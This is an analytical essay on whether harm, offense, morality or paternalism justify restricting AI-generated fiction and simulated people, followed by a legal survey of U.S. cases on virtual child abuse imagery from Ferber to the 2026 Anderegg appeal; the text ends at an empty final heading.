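# Harm, Offense and Morality as Reasons for Restricting AI-Generated Fiction and Simulated People

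## Four reasons to restrict content: harm, offense, immorality and the user's own good

Some laws forbid stories, pictures and videos even when no real person took part in making them. Companies that run AI systems also have their own rules, which forbid much that the law allows. Both kinds of rule matter more now that a written request is enough to get a convincing photograph, film or conversation partner. Philosophers of law have long debated what could justify such rules, and have mostly argued over four reasons: preventing harm to other people, sparing them offense, enforcing morality, and protecting the restricted person from himself.

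Suppose an adult asks an AI system for a photorealistic video in which a gang beats a man to death. The man is invented, no actor played him, and his face is not a real person's. The user watches the video alone at home and shows it to no one. Should the law forbid the video, and should the AI company refuse to make it?

Someone who cares only about harm to others has no reason to restrict such videos unless watching them makes people violent. Someone who also wants to spare people offense has no further reason, because the only viewer asked for the video. A believer in enforcing morality may still object that it is wrong to enjoy a killing, even a fake one. And a person who worries about the user may want to stop him for his own sake if watching such videos regularly is making him callous or miserable. In other circumstances, the first two people might object too, since the video could harm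 someone if the dying man had the face of the user's neighbour, and could offend many people if it were played in a railway station.

### Harm to other people

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), held that society may coerce an adult only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good, "either physical or moral", is not a sufficient reason. Under this harm principle, preventing harm to others is necessary to justify coercion but does not always justify it. For example, Mill points out in the last chapter that whoever wins a competitive examination causes the losers a real loss, and that society is right not to intervene.

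Whether speech is harmful enough to restrict can depend on the setting. In Mill's example, a newspaper should be free to print the opinion that corn-dealers starve the poor, but the authorities may punish a man who shouts the same opinion to an angry mob outside a corn-dealer's house, because there the words could quickly lead to somebody's injury. A killing shown on a private screen is closer to the newspaper case, and when the victim is invented, there is no real person for a mob to attack.

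Content might harm someone in three ways. *Production harm* is done to real people when the material is made. *Circulation harm* is done to a depicted person when the material spreads. *Downstream harm* is what viewers or users may later do to others because of the material. The video of the invented man does no circulation harm and, leaving aside whatever real footage the system learned from, no production harm, but it could still lead to downstream harm.

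Mill's discussion of poisons, also in the last chapter of *On Liberty*, bears on that possibility better than his corn-dealer example does. He thought a ban on selling poison would be right if people bought it only to commit murder. Because they also buy it for innocent purposes, he preferred to have the seller label the bottle and record who bought it. He warned that almost any legitimate freedom can fairly be described as making some crime easier. On drink, he thought the law should leave ordinary drunkards alone and put a special restriction on a person already convicted of violence while drunk. A state that followed this model would want evidence that violent videos lead to violence, and would look at users with a record of violence before banning the videos for everyone.

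Mill used the word "harm" fairly loosely. In *Harm to Self*, the third of four volumes on the moral limits of the criminal law, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg (1986) restates a tighter definition he had worked out earlier, in which a harm is a setback to someone's interests that also violates that person's rights. A boxer whose jaw is broken in a fight he agreed to has suffered a setback, but no one has violated his rights. A trespasser who crosses a field and leaves no trace has violated the owner's rights but has not set back his interests. Neither case counts as a harm under the harm principle, and nor does a merely unpleasant feeling.

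The invented man has no interests, so on this definition nothing can harm him, however convincingly he appears to suffer. A legislator also cannot simply relabel the coarsening of the user's character as harm. Plato thought that making a person worse always harms him, but Feinberg held that it leaves him worse off only if he already had an interest in being good. The definition does cover some indirect harm, since a person who harms a son also harms his mother if she has an interest in his welfare. Feinberg also did not rule out bans based on downstream harm. Writing about pornography, he was sceptical of simple causal explanations of male sexual violence, but accepted that criminal prohibitions could become legitimate if better evidence emerged. A believer in the harm principle can therefore support a ban on some fiction, provided there is evidence that it leads to harm.

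### Offense and the bus ride

In one short passage of *On Liberty*, however, Mill says that some acts that injure only the person who does them become a violation of "good manners" when done in public, and that society may then prohibit them. He means "offences against decency", which he doesn't discuss in detail. Philosophy Now's *JS Mill and Violations of Good Manners* contrasts this passage with Mill's view that people aren't harmed merely because they dislike or are repelled by what someone else does. The conflict eases a little because Mill says the objection is to publicity, and applies just as strongly to many acts that nobody condemns. Sex between a married couple would be an example. A decency law based on this objection restricts where people do things without interfering with their private conduct. But it still isn't obvious how a passer-by is harmed by seeing them.

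Feinberg gives up trying to fit such cases under harm and adds a second principle, the offense principle, which says that the need to prevent serious offense to other people is also a good reason for a criminal law, provided the law would work. To persuade readers, he describes an imaginary bus ride on which fellow passengers do one appalling thing after another. The political scientist Stanley Brubaker, who reviewed Feinberg's *Offense to Others* in 1986, counts thirty-one variations, from fingernails scraped across a slate to sexual acts in the next seat and mourners who cheerfully smash the face of a corpse. Most readers finish the example agreeing that the law may stop some of this.

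Simpson (2018), in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, argues that the passengers suffer because the scene captures their attention. The traveller has an important appointment and cannot reasonably leave. The scene takes over her mind, as a neighbour's drilling would, and so limits her freedom to get on with her own business. Offense on this account is a kind of nuisance, and Feinberg takes his method for judging it from nuisance law.

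The method is to weigh how serious the offense is against how reasonable the conduct is. An offense is more serious if it is intense and lasting, if most people would share it, and if unwilling witnesses cannot easily avoid it and did not knowingly accept the risk. Conduct is more reasonable if it matters a great deal to the person doing it, has some value for society, could not have been done at a less offensive time or place, suits the neighbourhood, and is not motivated by spite. Here is the test applied to the video of the beating, once on the user's own screen and once on a public one.

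| Factor | Alone at home | On a screen in a railway station |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity and duration | Little or none: the viewer wanted it | Strong, and for some people lasting |
| Extent | One viewer | Most passengers would share the reaction |
| Avoidability | He can close the window | Poor: people have trains to catch |
| Consent | Full | None |
| Value to the person and to society | Some to him, little to others | Much the same |
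| Alternatives | This already is the discreet option | He could have watched it at home |
| Motive | No one to spite | Quite possibly spite |
| Place | Private | About as public as a place can be |

In the private case there is little to weigh, because Feinberg lets full consent override every other factor. He holds that people cannot be wronged by what they have agreed to. A chatbot may produce something nastier than the user wanted, which briefly makes the user an unwilling witness, but this is a small matter on Feinberg's scale. He dismissed an unwanted obscenity on the radio as a "mosquito bite" (a phrase Brubaker quotes), since the listener can switch off the set.

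### Offense at what other people do in private

Even a woman who has never seen the video may be appalled to learn that men sit at home generating videos of killings. Feinberg calls this profound offense, which a person can feel just from knowing that something goes on. It also differs from ordinary offense in that she is upset because she thinks the conduct is wrong, rather than thinking it wrong because it upsets her.

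If profound offense counted in the weighing test, it could outweigh everything else. It is intense, sometimes very widespread, and impossible to avoid, since people can't look away from something they merely know about. In a passage that Brubaker quotes, the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart writes that the only freedom left would be "liberty to do those things to which no one seriously objects". Mill had made the related point in *On Liberty* that one person's annoyance at another's opinion is no more on a par with the other's attachment to it than a thief's wish to take a purse is with the owner's wish to keep it.

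Feinberg concedes that his balancing test does not fully remove the danger, so he also argues from the nature of the complaint. The offended woman's outrage is impersonal, because she does not claim that anyone has done something to her. But the offense principle, properly understood, covers only offense that violates the offended person's own rights. If the state punishes the user because of her outrage, it must be punishing him because his conduct is immoral. That would be legal moralism, which liberals reject. Feinberg concludes that there is probably no liberal argument for punishing harmless private conduct to prevent this kind of offense.

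He allows two exceptions, according to Brubaker. The first covers a widow who learns that researchers destroyed her late husband's face in an experiment, because her offense is personal. The second covers an establishment that advertises its private horrors with a neon sign, because the sign is public. Neither covers a video of an invented man on a private computer.

Brubaker thinks the argument works only for readers who are already liberals. Someone who feels deep revulsion at the mutilation of corpses, and is told by Feinberg that liberals by definition cannot act on it, may well decide that liberalism is mistaken. This objection is especially awkward for Feinberg because his method is to show readers which principles best fit the convictions they already hold. On that method, a reader who is more certain that a practice is vile than that the law should ignore vileness has no reason to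 accept the argument.

Simester and von Hirsch (2002), in *Rethinking the Offense Principle*, make a different criticism. They think the offense principle justifies too many restrictions, because Feinberg does not ask whether the offended people have good reason to be offended. His test could support a ban on begging if enough people found beggars sufficiently irritating. They also argue that a man whose Day-Glo orange tie irritates a stranger has not wronged the stranger, and punishment implies that somebody did wrong. They would also require that the conduct be wrongful for some further reason, such as insulting people or involving them in someone else's intimate life against their will, neither of which private chatbot output does.

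This criticism also exposes a tension in Feinberg's position. When he discusses the bus, he is willing to protect even unreasonable sensibilities and pays little attention to whether the passengers' rights are at stake, but when he discusses bare knowledge, he treats the offended person's rights as decisive. *Feinberg on Offense*, a set of lecture notes from Pomona College, raises a similar puzzle about where the relevant rights come from. The liberal can resolve the tension by requiring a wrong to the offended person in every case, but must then explain why the passenger has a right to an untroubled ride and the woman at home has no right to an untroubled mind. The most promising explanation is captured attention, since the passenger is kept from doing what she set out to do and the woman at home is not.

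Simpson distinguishes the immediate flinch at a foul smell or a gory image from more lasting offense, in which a person broods on what an episode means. He worries that laws against offense encourage people to take more of it, though he offers this as a conjecture about a probable tendency, not a measured effect. If he is right, it should matter most for offense at bare knowledge, which involves no flinch and consists almost entirely of brooding.

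### Enforcing morality

Feinberg's argument pushes the objector towards legal moralism, the view that the state may forbid conduct because it is immoral, even if it neither harms nor offends anyone. Many people would accept that view willingly. Its best-known modern defence came from the English judge Patrick Devlin, after a government committee recommended in 1957 that sex between consenting men in private should no longer be a crime. The committee had argued that an area of private morality is not the law's business. Devlin denied that anyone could define such an area in advance.

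Devlin's case was partly about society's survival. In *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, Feinberg describes Devlin's view that shared moral convictions are "invisible bonds" holding a community together, and suggests that this is really an argument from harm, with society as the victim. If so, Devlin needs evidence of that harm. In *Law, Liberty and Morality* (1963), Hart found no proof that private departures from accepted sexual morality weaken a society, and compared the claim to the emperor Justinian's belief that homosexuality caused earthquakes. He added that a society's moral code can change without the society coming to an end. He also distinguished the morality that a population happens to hold from the critical standards used to judge it. Most people's condemnation of an act is part of the morality they hold, and does not show that they are right to condemn it, let alone to punish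 it.

Devlin was more moderate than this exchange suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law*, he held that an act's immorality gave society only a "prima facie right to legislate", which other considerations could defeat, including privacy and a presumption in favour of as much individual freedom as society could bear. He thought that society should not tolerate cruelty to animals but could tolerate private homosexual acts, though he regarded both as wrong. He distinguished such cases by how widespread and how intense the public's condemnation was. By that test, the video of the beating would probably be tolerated, since many people pay to watch killings at the cinema. Sexual images of invented children would be much less likely to be tolerated.

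Later moralists have mostly dropped Devlin's reliance on public feeling but kept the structure of his argument, which is to find a real wrong and then ask whether privacy, freedom or the practical drawbacks of a ban outweigh it. They also use the reasoning behind the harm principle to support their own view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the American legal philosopher Michael Moore argues that people care about harm to unwilling victims because causing it breaches a moral obligation. If so, the state has reason to prevent such harm because causing it is wrong, and a *harmless wrong*, an act that is wrong although it sets back nobody's interests, also gives the state some reason to act.

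Feinberg grants that harmless wrongs exist but denies that they justify punishment, and he devotes his fourth volume to the question. Devlin's argument about sentencing gave him more trouble than the talk of invisible bonds. Judges routinely give the more wicked of two offenders a heavier sentence, and Devlin asked how immorality could lengthen a sentence yet be irrelevant to what counts as a crime. In *Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate*, Feinberg thinks the liberal can answer this, and he builds on some brief remarks by Hart. Hart had separated the question of what the state may punish at all from the question of how severely it should punish a person who has done one of those things. A liberal can use harm to answer the first question and let blame affect the answer to the second. The reply seems sound, though a moralist may fairly ask why blame should influence sentences but not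 which acts the legislature makes criminal.

American courts have ruled on these questions while philosophers still debate them. *Harm and Offense Today* (2024), an article in the *Wayne Law Review*, collects recent American decisions that upheld bans on public nudity. In a 2017 case from Chicago, a federal appeals court treated the promotion of "traditional moral norms and public order" as a self-evident public interest. Feinberg thought that American obscenity law, too, was legal moralism expressed in the language of offense.

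### The user's own good

Paternalism means restricting people for their own good. Feinberg defines legal paternalism as the view that preventing physical, psychological or economic harm to the person who acts is always a good reason to prohibit the act. Mill and Feinberg both reject it for adults, though Feinberg notes that even Hart reluctantly accepted it. Feinberg also admits that the name is a bit unfair, since it suggests that the state treats adults as children, while many laws that hardly anyone wants to repeal seem to rest on this reason.

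Philosophers now distinguish hard paternalism, which overrules a person's own choice, from a milder soft paternalism, which intervenes when the choice is not really his own, for example because of ignorance or incapacity. Mill gives an example of the soft form in *On Liberty*. A man is about to step onto a bridge that an official knows is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. The official may grab him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the official should warn him and let him choose. Mill makes exceptions for children, the delirious, and anyone in a "state of excitement or absorption" that interferes with his judgment. That phrase also describes a man in his fifth hour with an artificial companion.

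A paternalist argument for restricting the video must rest on a claim about its effect on the user, such as that it disturbs his sleep or that he can no longer stop. Feinberg treats the claim that it will make him a worse person differently. He classes it as moralistic paternalism, where the supposed injury is to character, and suspects that it is moralism presented as paternalism.

### Refusing is different from punishing

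All of this concerns the state, which can fine and imprison people. A company that declines to generate the video does neither. Mill argues in the fourth chapter of *On Liberty* that no individual may punish a person for faults that concern only himself, but everyone may think less of him, warn others about him and avoid his company. He may suffer a good deal as a result, but he has no complaint so long as the suffering follows naturally from other people's use of their own freedom and nobody inflicts it on him as a penalty.

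So a reason too weak to justify a criminal law may still justify a refusal. A novelist can turn down a commission for a torture scene because she finds it repellent and does not want to be the one who writes it, without having to show that the scene would hurt anyone. An AI company can say something similar about what its own system produces. Profound offense and moral disapproval, which Feinberg keeps out of the criminal law, are ordinary grounds for not taking part.

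The main limit of this comparison comes from Mill himself, who meant the harm principle to govern "the moral coercion of public opinion" as well as legal penalties. He feared that social pressure could be worse than political oppression, because it "leaves fewer means of escape" and reaches further into the details of life. A customer refused by one novelist can go to another. But if a handful of companies supplied nearly all the tools for making images and stories, and all refused the same things, the customer would have almost nowhere else to go. Their separate refusals would together be something like a ban, though no legislature had voted for it. The fewer alternatives a user has, the less a refusal is mere avoidance. It is also less clear that a company has tastes to respect, since Mill was defending the individuality of persons and a company's distaste may only reflect that of its advertisers.

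Companies can also blur the reasons. Feinberg describes a factory whose workers need permission to go to the toilet. The workers call the rule paternalistic, but the management cares only about output, not about their good. Similarly, a company may tell a user it is declining a request for his wellbeing when it is worried about headlines. Concern for reputation may be a fair business reason, but it is not paternalism in the benevolent sense, so a defender of the rule should not get credit for benevolence.

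The freedom to refuse also doesn't settle what the state may require of sellers. Mill thought a ban on selling something chiefly infringed the *buyer's* liberty. But in the final chapter of *On Liberty* he also called drink-sellers' interest in their customers drinking too much "a real evil" that justifies restrictions and guarantees which would otherwise be illegitimate. He could not decide whether the law might punish the keeper of a gambling-house but not the gamblers. A company that earns more the longer a user spends with an invented companion raises the same difficulty.

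### Three kinds of simulated person, and four questions

A simulated person here means a depiction or an interactive character that looks or behaves like a human being. Some are modelled on a real person, who can suffer circulation harm and may have been wronged even if he never finds out. Some are invented, like the man in the video, and have no interests that could be set back. Some are interactive. They answer, remember and appear to react, so the user does things to them or with them instead of only watching, which makes it easier to worry about his habits and his attachment. If an interactive character is modelled on a real person, both sets of concerns apply.

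Since legislators and companies often give several reasons for one rule, or none, it is useful to take the reasons away one at a time and see whether the rule is still standing. Four questions do this. Would the rule still apply if:

- the content depicted no real person?
- no unwilling person saw it?
- no harmful act followed?
- the user were a consenting adult?

A law against showing violent films on station screens is about offense, because it would no longer apply if there were no unwilling viewers. A law against the private video of the invented man would still apply after all four questions. Its defenders would have to appeal to morality or hard paternalism, because an adult's consent rules out only soft paternalism.

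Survival is strong evidence of such a motive, but not proof. Lawmakers sometimes draw a rule wider than its purpose because they cannot enforce a narrower one. If investigators could not tell footage of an invented victim from footage of a real one, a state might ban both to protect real people by catching those who make the real kind. *On Liberty* describes the same problem with poison, where any restriction aimed at murderers also falls on people who want to kill rats.

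## Abuse images of children who do not exist: American law from Ferber to Anderegg

The United States government has made almost exactly this argument about sexual images of children, and the courts have rejected it twice. The Supreme Court rejected it in 2002, when few people could make a convincing picture of a child who did not exist. A federal appeals court rejected it again on 25 August 2026, in a case about AI-generated images. Two of its three judges said they would welcome new guidance from the Supreme Court.

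American statutes still use the term "child pornography", but many judges now prefer *child sexual abuse material*, or CSAM. *Virtual CSAM* depicts no actual child. Obscenity law, which developed around films of adults, and the law on the abuse of real children both bear on it. In *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*, Judge Lee (2026) had to decide which of them governs a picture of an invented child on a man's own laptop, and the answer depends on the reasons earlier judges gave.

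### Obscenity and the exception for the home

In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), Georgia had convicted a man of possessing three reels of obscene film that police found in his house. The state said it was entitled to protect his mind from the effects of obscenity, but the Supreme Court disagreed. *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), available in full from Law.co, quotes the ruling's best-known line, that the state has no "business telling a man, sitting alone in his own house", which books to read or which films to watch.

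Georgia's reason was paternalistic, probably in the way Feinberg calls moralistic, since the supposed injury was to Stanley's mind rather than his health or finances. The Court rejected that reason, and Stanley won because he kept the films in his own home. The Court did not find any value in the films or make obscenity protected speech.

The exception has stayed narrow. Over the next few years the Court held that the right to keep an obscene film at home does not include a right to buy one, import one for private use, or carry one across a state line. American Prohibition similarly let people drink alcohol at home that nobody could lawfully sell or deliver to them.

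The Supreme Court set out the present definition of obscenity in *Miller v. California* (1973). A work is obscene if the average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that it appeals to a "prurient" (roughly, an unhealthy) interest in sex, if it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and if as a whole it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Jurors apply their own community's standards to the first two parts of this test but not to the third. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the work harmed anyone, or that it offended anyone, since the test depends on how an average person would react, whether or not such a person ever saw the work. A prosecutor who relies on community standards relies on what Hart called the morality a population happens to hold.

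The Court decided *Paris Adult Theatre I v. Slaton*, a case about two Atlanta cinemas that showed sexual films to adults, on the same day. The majority held that Georgia could suppress obscene films even when the whole audience consented. It appealed to the quality of community life and a decent public environment, and said that the state did not need conclusive proof that obscenity leads to crime. Feinberg's offense principle cannot support that result, because under his test the audience's consent would rule out a ban. The majority's main reason was public morality, and a possible link to crime was secondary. The Court also refused to extend the privacy that *Stanley* protected in the home to commercial theaters.

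### Images of real children

*New York v. Ferber* (1982) began when a man sold an undercover police officer two films of boys. New York law forbade anyone to use a child under sixteen in a sexual performance or to sell the resulting material, whether or not it was obscene. The state's highest court found the law too broad because it could cover medical and educational works. The Supreme Court upheld the law and treated such material as a separate category that the First Amendment does not protect and the Miller test for obscenity does not govern.

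Most of the Court's reasons concerned the children. Making the films involved abusing them, the films were a permanent record of the abuse, and every further sale made the injury worse. Sales also gave people a financial motive to make more. The Court thought that whatever value such performances had was very slight. In this report's terms, the ruling relies on production harm and circulation harm, so Mill and Feinberg could both accept it without giving up their principles.

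Eight years later, the Court decided *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), in which a man relied on *Stanley* after police found four sexually explicit photographs of adolescents in his home. The Court replied that Ohio, unlike Georgia, was not claiming any "paternalistic interest in regulating Osborne's mind" but was trying to destroy a market. If people faced prison for keeping the pictures, fewer would seek them out, and fewer children would suffer in the making of new ones.

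That reasoning applies better to someone who buys the pictures than to someone who copies them for free, but the Court had two supporting points. The pictures permanently record a victim's abuse however their owner got them, and there was evidence that offenders show such material to children to seduce them. The Court therefore put preventing harm above the privacy of the home, and neither Ferber nor Osborne rests on how disgusting the pictures are.

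### The four arguments of 2002

Congress widened the ban in 1996 with the Child Pornography Prevention Act, which covered any image, including a computer-generated one, that "is, or appears to be" of a minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct. A trade association for the adult-entertainment industry challenged the law, and the Supreme Court struck down the "appears to be" provision in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002).

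The government could not defend the law as an obscenity law, because Congress had not tied it to the Miller test. It therefore had to rely on Ferber, whose reasoning depended on a real child having been photographed or filmed. The Court said that virtual images are not "intrinsically related" to the sexual abuse of children. It did not rule on altered photographs of real, identifiable children, whose own interests are at stake. The government made four further arguments.

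The government first argued that offenders could use virtual images to groom children. The Court answered that the state cannot ban speech fit for adults because some of it may reach children. In Osborne, the Court had counted grooming as a reason for a ban, but only alongside the injury to the children in the pictures, and it now treated that injury as the basis of the earlier decision. The state can still punish an adult for showing such an image to a child, which is the act that would cause the harm.

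The government also argued from downstream harm, claiming that virtual images whet offenders' appetites and encourage them to act. The Court replied that a mere tendency to encourage crime is not enough, and that the government had shown only a remote connection between the images and any resulting abuse. It left open the possibility that a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" might be enough, and a follower of Feinberg would largely agree.

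The government also argued that it could not eliminate the market for real images while virtual ones circulated. The Court found this implausible. It reasoned that if the two were interchangeable, virtual images would drive out real ones, because few pornographers would risk prison for abusing children when they could make the same images by computer.

That reply is clever, but it assumes that people abuse children in order to have pictures to sell. A Senate committee reported the following year that the pictures are a by-product of the abuse, not the main reason for it. If so, neither cheap substitutes nor drying up the market would save many children, which is a problem for Osborne as well as for the Court's reply.

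The government's last argument was that prosecutors would struggle to convict people who had abused actual children, because virtual and real images were becoming hard to tell apart. The Court held that the government may not suppress lawful speech as a means of suppressing unlawful speech, and that speech does not lose its protection by resembling unprotected speech.

### From harm to obscenity

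Congress tried again in 2003 with the PROTECT Act. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Hall and Carpenter (2026) quote at length from the Senate report on the bill. They are defence lawyers trying to win a case, but the quotations are useful because they show Congress taking two quite different approaches.

One approach dealt with proof by letting prosecutors bring a case if the child in an image was virtually indistinguishable from an actual minor. The defendant had a complete defence if he could show that nobody had used an actual minor to make the image, so the crime still concerned a real child. According to the report, defendants were escaping by claiming that any image might be virtual, but the report also acknowledged that wholly virtual images were still prohibitively expensive to produce.

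The other approach produced 18 U.S.C. § 1466A, which covers "a visual depiction of any kind, including a drawing, cartoon, sculpture, or painting". One branch requires that the work depict a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct and be obscene. Under a separate provision, the minor need not exist. No juror could mistake a pencil drawing for evidence of abuse, so the difficulty of telling real images from fake ones cannot be why the section covers drawings.

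Pfefferkorn notes in *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery* that the First Amendment protects neither obscene virtual images nor images of real abuse, but for different reasons. After its harm argument failed in court, Congress could still punish most of the same pictures as obscene, because most juries would find them so. Section 1466A takes its penalties for making, distributing and receiving such works from the statute on real abuse images. Using the same penalties is hard to explain if sentences depend on harm. It is hard to justify even under the liberal reply to Devlin, which lets blame affect how severely the state punishes someone, because a man who drew a picture seems less to blame than one who traded in records of a child's abuse.

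A second branch of the section covers images that appear to show a minor in sexual intercourse and that lack serious value. It uses only the last part of the Miller test and omits community standards, so it is closer to the law that the Court struck down in 2002.

The case of Eddie Seaton shows how far the obscenity branch reaches. Investigators found cartoons on his computer that depicted a boy with an older woman. His lawyers say the cartoons were hand-drawn, no real child was involved and nobody could think one was. A jury convicted him under § 1466A. It also convicted him of possessing actual abuse images, which investigators had recovered from a part of his hard drive that his lawyers say he could not access. He contested that conviction on other grounds.

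Seaton challenged his cartoon conviction by arguing that the law could not apply to images that depict no real person. The Eighth Circuit briefly rejected this in *United States v. Eddie Seaton*. The statute covers obscene images, which the First Amendment does not protect "regardless of whether the images depict real ...". *Free Speech Coalition* did not help him, because the 1996 law at issue in that case had reached far beyond obscenity.

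This seems to be a correct application of Miller. Seaton's lawyers argue that a rough cartoon cannot be obscene because no child was involved, but obscenity law has never required that a real person be involved. Their objection, if it has force, is to obscenity law itself, which punishes people without requiring proof that they injured anyone.

They took it to the Supreme Court in March 2026. The Solicitor General, who represents the government there, waived the right to respond unless the Court requested a response (Sauer, 2026, *Waiver*). The Court did not request one, and on 20 April it denied Seaton's petition without comment, along with dozens of others (Supreme Court, 2026, *Order List*). The denial leaves the conviction in place but does not endorse the appeals court's reasoning.

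### United States v. Anderegg

Four months later another appeals court reached what looks like the opposite result in a case about a photorealistic version of the same kind of material. In October 2023, Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent a minor what appeared to be AI-generated abuse images. The government alleges that the user was Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, and that he had made hundreds of such images on his laptop with an AI image generator. The government concedes that none of the charged images depicts an actual child or can be linked to one. There has been no trial, and the judges took the allegations as true for the appeal.

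Prosecutors charged Anderegg with four offenses under § 1466A, for producing obscene images of minors, distributing them, transferring them to a child under sixteen, and possessing them. The trial judge dismissed the possession charge but not the other three. The government appealed the dismissal, so possession was the only charge before the Seventh Circuit. At the hearing, the government conceded that this charge rested solely on Anderegg's having the images in his home. The question on appeal was therefore very narrow, and very close to the one in Stanley.

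Prosecutors tried to distinguish Stanley in two ways. They pointed out that the federal charge required a link to interstate commerce, and that Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines. The court thought this requirement only gave Congress the power to legislate. It agreed with the trial judge that Stanley's reels had almost certainly crossed state lines too, which had made no difference to the 1969 decision. The government also argued that Stanley covered only obscene films of adults. The court answered that the decision depended on where the films were kept, not on who appeared in them.

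The government could still try to show a stronger reason for entering the home, as in Osborne. It argued that Free Speech Coalition was no obstacle, because the images in that case were not obscene and Anderegg's were. Obscene pictures do get less protection than other pictures, except in the home. Stanley had already held that obscenity is not a sufficient reason there, so the government also needed to show some harm. Obscenity is an affront to the community, and it does not make a picture any more useful to a groomer or any more likely to incite an offender.

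The government cited the same four harms as in 2002. On grooming, the court accepted that abusers use obscene images to groom children, and that realistic virtual images may be more dangerous than the cartoons and video games the Supreme Court had mentioned. But the Supreme Court had flatly rejected the same argument, and the court could not ignore that. Anderegg allegedly sent images to a minor, and the charge covering this is still pending. On encouragement, the Supreme Court had left room for better evidence, but the government offered none. The judges set passages from its 2001 and 2025 briefs side by side to show that it was repeating itself, and noted that their own look at the research was inconclusive. They rejected the market argument by quoting the Supreme Court's 2002 answer to it.

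The government relied mainly on changes in technology. It said generated images had become so realistic that investigators would waste time searching for children who do not exist, and people with real abuse images could claim they were artificial. It urged the court not to follow a decision made when the internet was new. The judges admitted to misgivings, but held that a precedent still applies when technology changes, since only the Supreme Court can overrule its own decisions.

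The ruling supports the liberal position less strongly than its result suggests. The judges found that the Supreme Court had already answered every argument put to them, and made no finding of their own that private possession is harmless.

The ruling also does not squarely contradict Seaton's case. As the Eighth Circuit describes it, the jury convicted Seaton of *receiving* obscene images, and Stanley has never protected receipt. The same court upheld the possession provision in 2019, but that challenge was to the provision as a whole, whereas Anderegg challenged only its use against him. Together, the decisions mean that a man who downloads an obscene cartoon may commit a crime by receiving it but, at least in the Seventh Circuit's states (Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin), may commit no further crime by keeping it on his computer.

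Here is roughly where the law stands.

| | A real child | An invented child, obscene | An invented child, not obscene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distributing | Crime (Ferber) | Crime (§ 1466A) | Protected (Free Speech Coalition) |
| Keeping at home | Crime (Osborne) | Protected in the Seventh Circuit (Anderegg) | Protected (Free Speech Coalition) |

Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *7th Circuit affirms First Amendment bars criminal count* (2026), a blog post from early September, predicts that Anderegg is likely to reach the Supreme Court. In November, Calvert's *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must* (2026) argued that the Anderegg decision shows why the Court needs to clarify the law on obscenity and virtual CSAM.

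### Abuse images in the training data

Judge Lee also wrote a separate concurrence, which Judge Kolar joined. Part of it concerns a harm that the government had not mentioned. According to research that the concurrence cites, a major dataset for training image generators contained hundreds of images of real abuse. The judges in 2002 could assume that no real child was involved in making a virtual image, but that may no longer be true. Lee suggests that demand for generated images could increase demand for real ones to train models on, which would bring back the concerns in Osborne.

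This is the only argument in the case that could connect a picture of an invented child to production harm, but it needs more evidence than the concurrence provides. Hundreds of abuse images in a large dataset show that its compilers were careless, or worse, but not that anyone commissioned or paid for abuse to improve a model. Osborne's reasoning would apply only if somebody were seeking out such images because customers want what the model can then produce. Lee says only that the market "may" have this effect, and that the record was insufficient to decide.

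Another version of the argument does not depend on demand. The children in the dataset are real, and under Ferber the continued circulation of their images injures them, so each copying of the dataset injures them again. But the people who assemble and copy the data commit that wrong. A user who generates a face belonging to none of those children does not circulate their pictures, even if he benefits from what those people did.

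Either version would lead to a rule about how developers build models. The rule would not apply to a cartoonist, or to a system whose developers had kept such images out of the training data.

### Why distribution but not possession?

Suppose a man draws an obscene picture of an invented child and gives it to a friend who has asked for it. Both are adults, and neither shows it to anyone else. The gift is a crime under § 1466A. If the friend then keeps the picture in a drawer, Anderegg protects at least his possession of it. What could explain the difference?

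Harm to the child in the picture cannot explain why the law punishes distribution but not private possession, because there is no child. The risk that viewers will go on to harm real children doesn't explain it well either. If looking at such pictures makes people dangerous, someone who receives them as a gift is at least as dangerous looking at them alone at home as he was when he accepted them. One could reply that distribution increases the number of viewers and therefore the risk. That would justify treating distribution as the more serious offence, but it would hardly justify treating possession as no offence at all.

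Offense to others explains a ban on posting the picture in a public square, but not a ban on handing it to someone who wants it. Paternalism mainly supports a ban on looking at the picture, since that is when the user's own good is at stake, but Stanley protects looking at it.

Legal moralism gives a reason to punish giving someone an obscene picture and, at first sight, keeping one, since the picture is equally vile in both cases. Devlin, however, allowed privacy to defeat the case for a ban, and American obscenity law works the same way. The community's moral standards supply the reason for the ban, but a separate right of privacy protects people who keep the material at home. In 1971 the Supreme Court said that people's rights to view such material in private do not depend on whether the Constitution protects obscenity.

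A defender of the law might prefer a more public kind of moralism, on which an open trade in such material is wrong because it changes the community that everybody has to live in. Parts of Paris Adult Theatre can be read this way, as can Candeub (2026), *Restoring Obscenity Regulation in an Internet Age*, an essay for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Candeub holds that when obscenity floods a society, its people become less inclined to marry and the society itself grows "more debased and corrupt". The claim about marriage is a testable prediction about harm, while the claim about debasement is a moral judgment. This kind of moralism explains why selling such material in a shop differs from keeping it in a drawer at home. It less easily explains why one friend should not give it to another, since a private gift does not expose the wider community to it.

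The four questions give a similar result. The rule in Ferber stops applying at the first question if the content depicts no real person. Section 1466A's ban on distribution still applies after all four. One of Anderegg's charges, sending obscene material to a child under sixteen, differs because the law behind it needs no moralism. The recipient is neither an adult nor able to consent, so a liberal can support that law whether the picture shows a real person, an invented one or a cartoon.

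The charge of producing the images is the hardest to explain. When police searched Stanley's house, people who possessed a film had usually got it from somewhere else, but someone with an image generator can make a picture and keep it at home. The production charge against Anderegg still stands and was not before the appeals court, so he could in principle go to prison for making at home what he had a right to keep there. Privacy seems to cover both acts equally well, and perhaps a court will extend Stanley to solitary production. If it doesn't, the right to possess will give little protection to the people most likely to rely on it, because almost everyone who has a generated image either made it or received it.

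### When nobody can tell the difference

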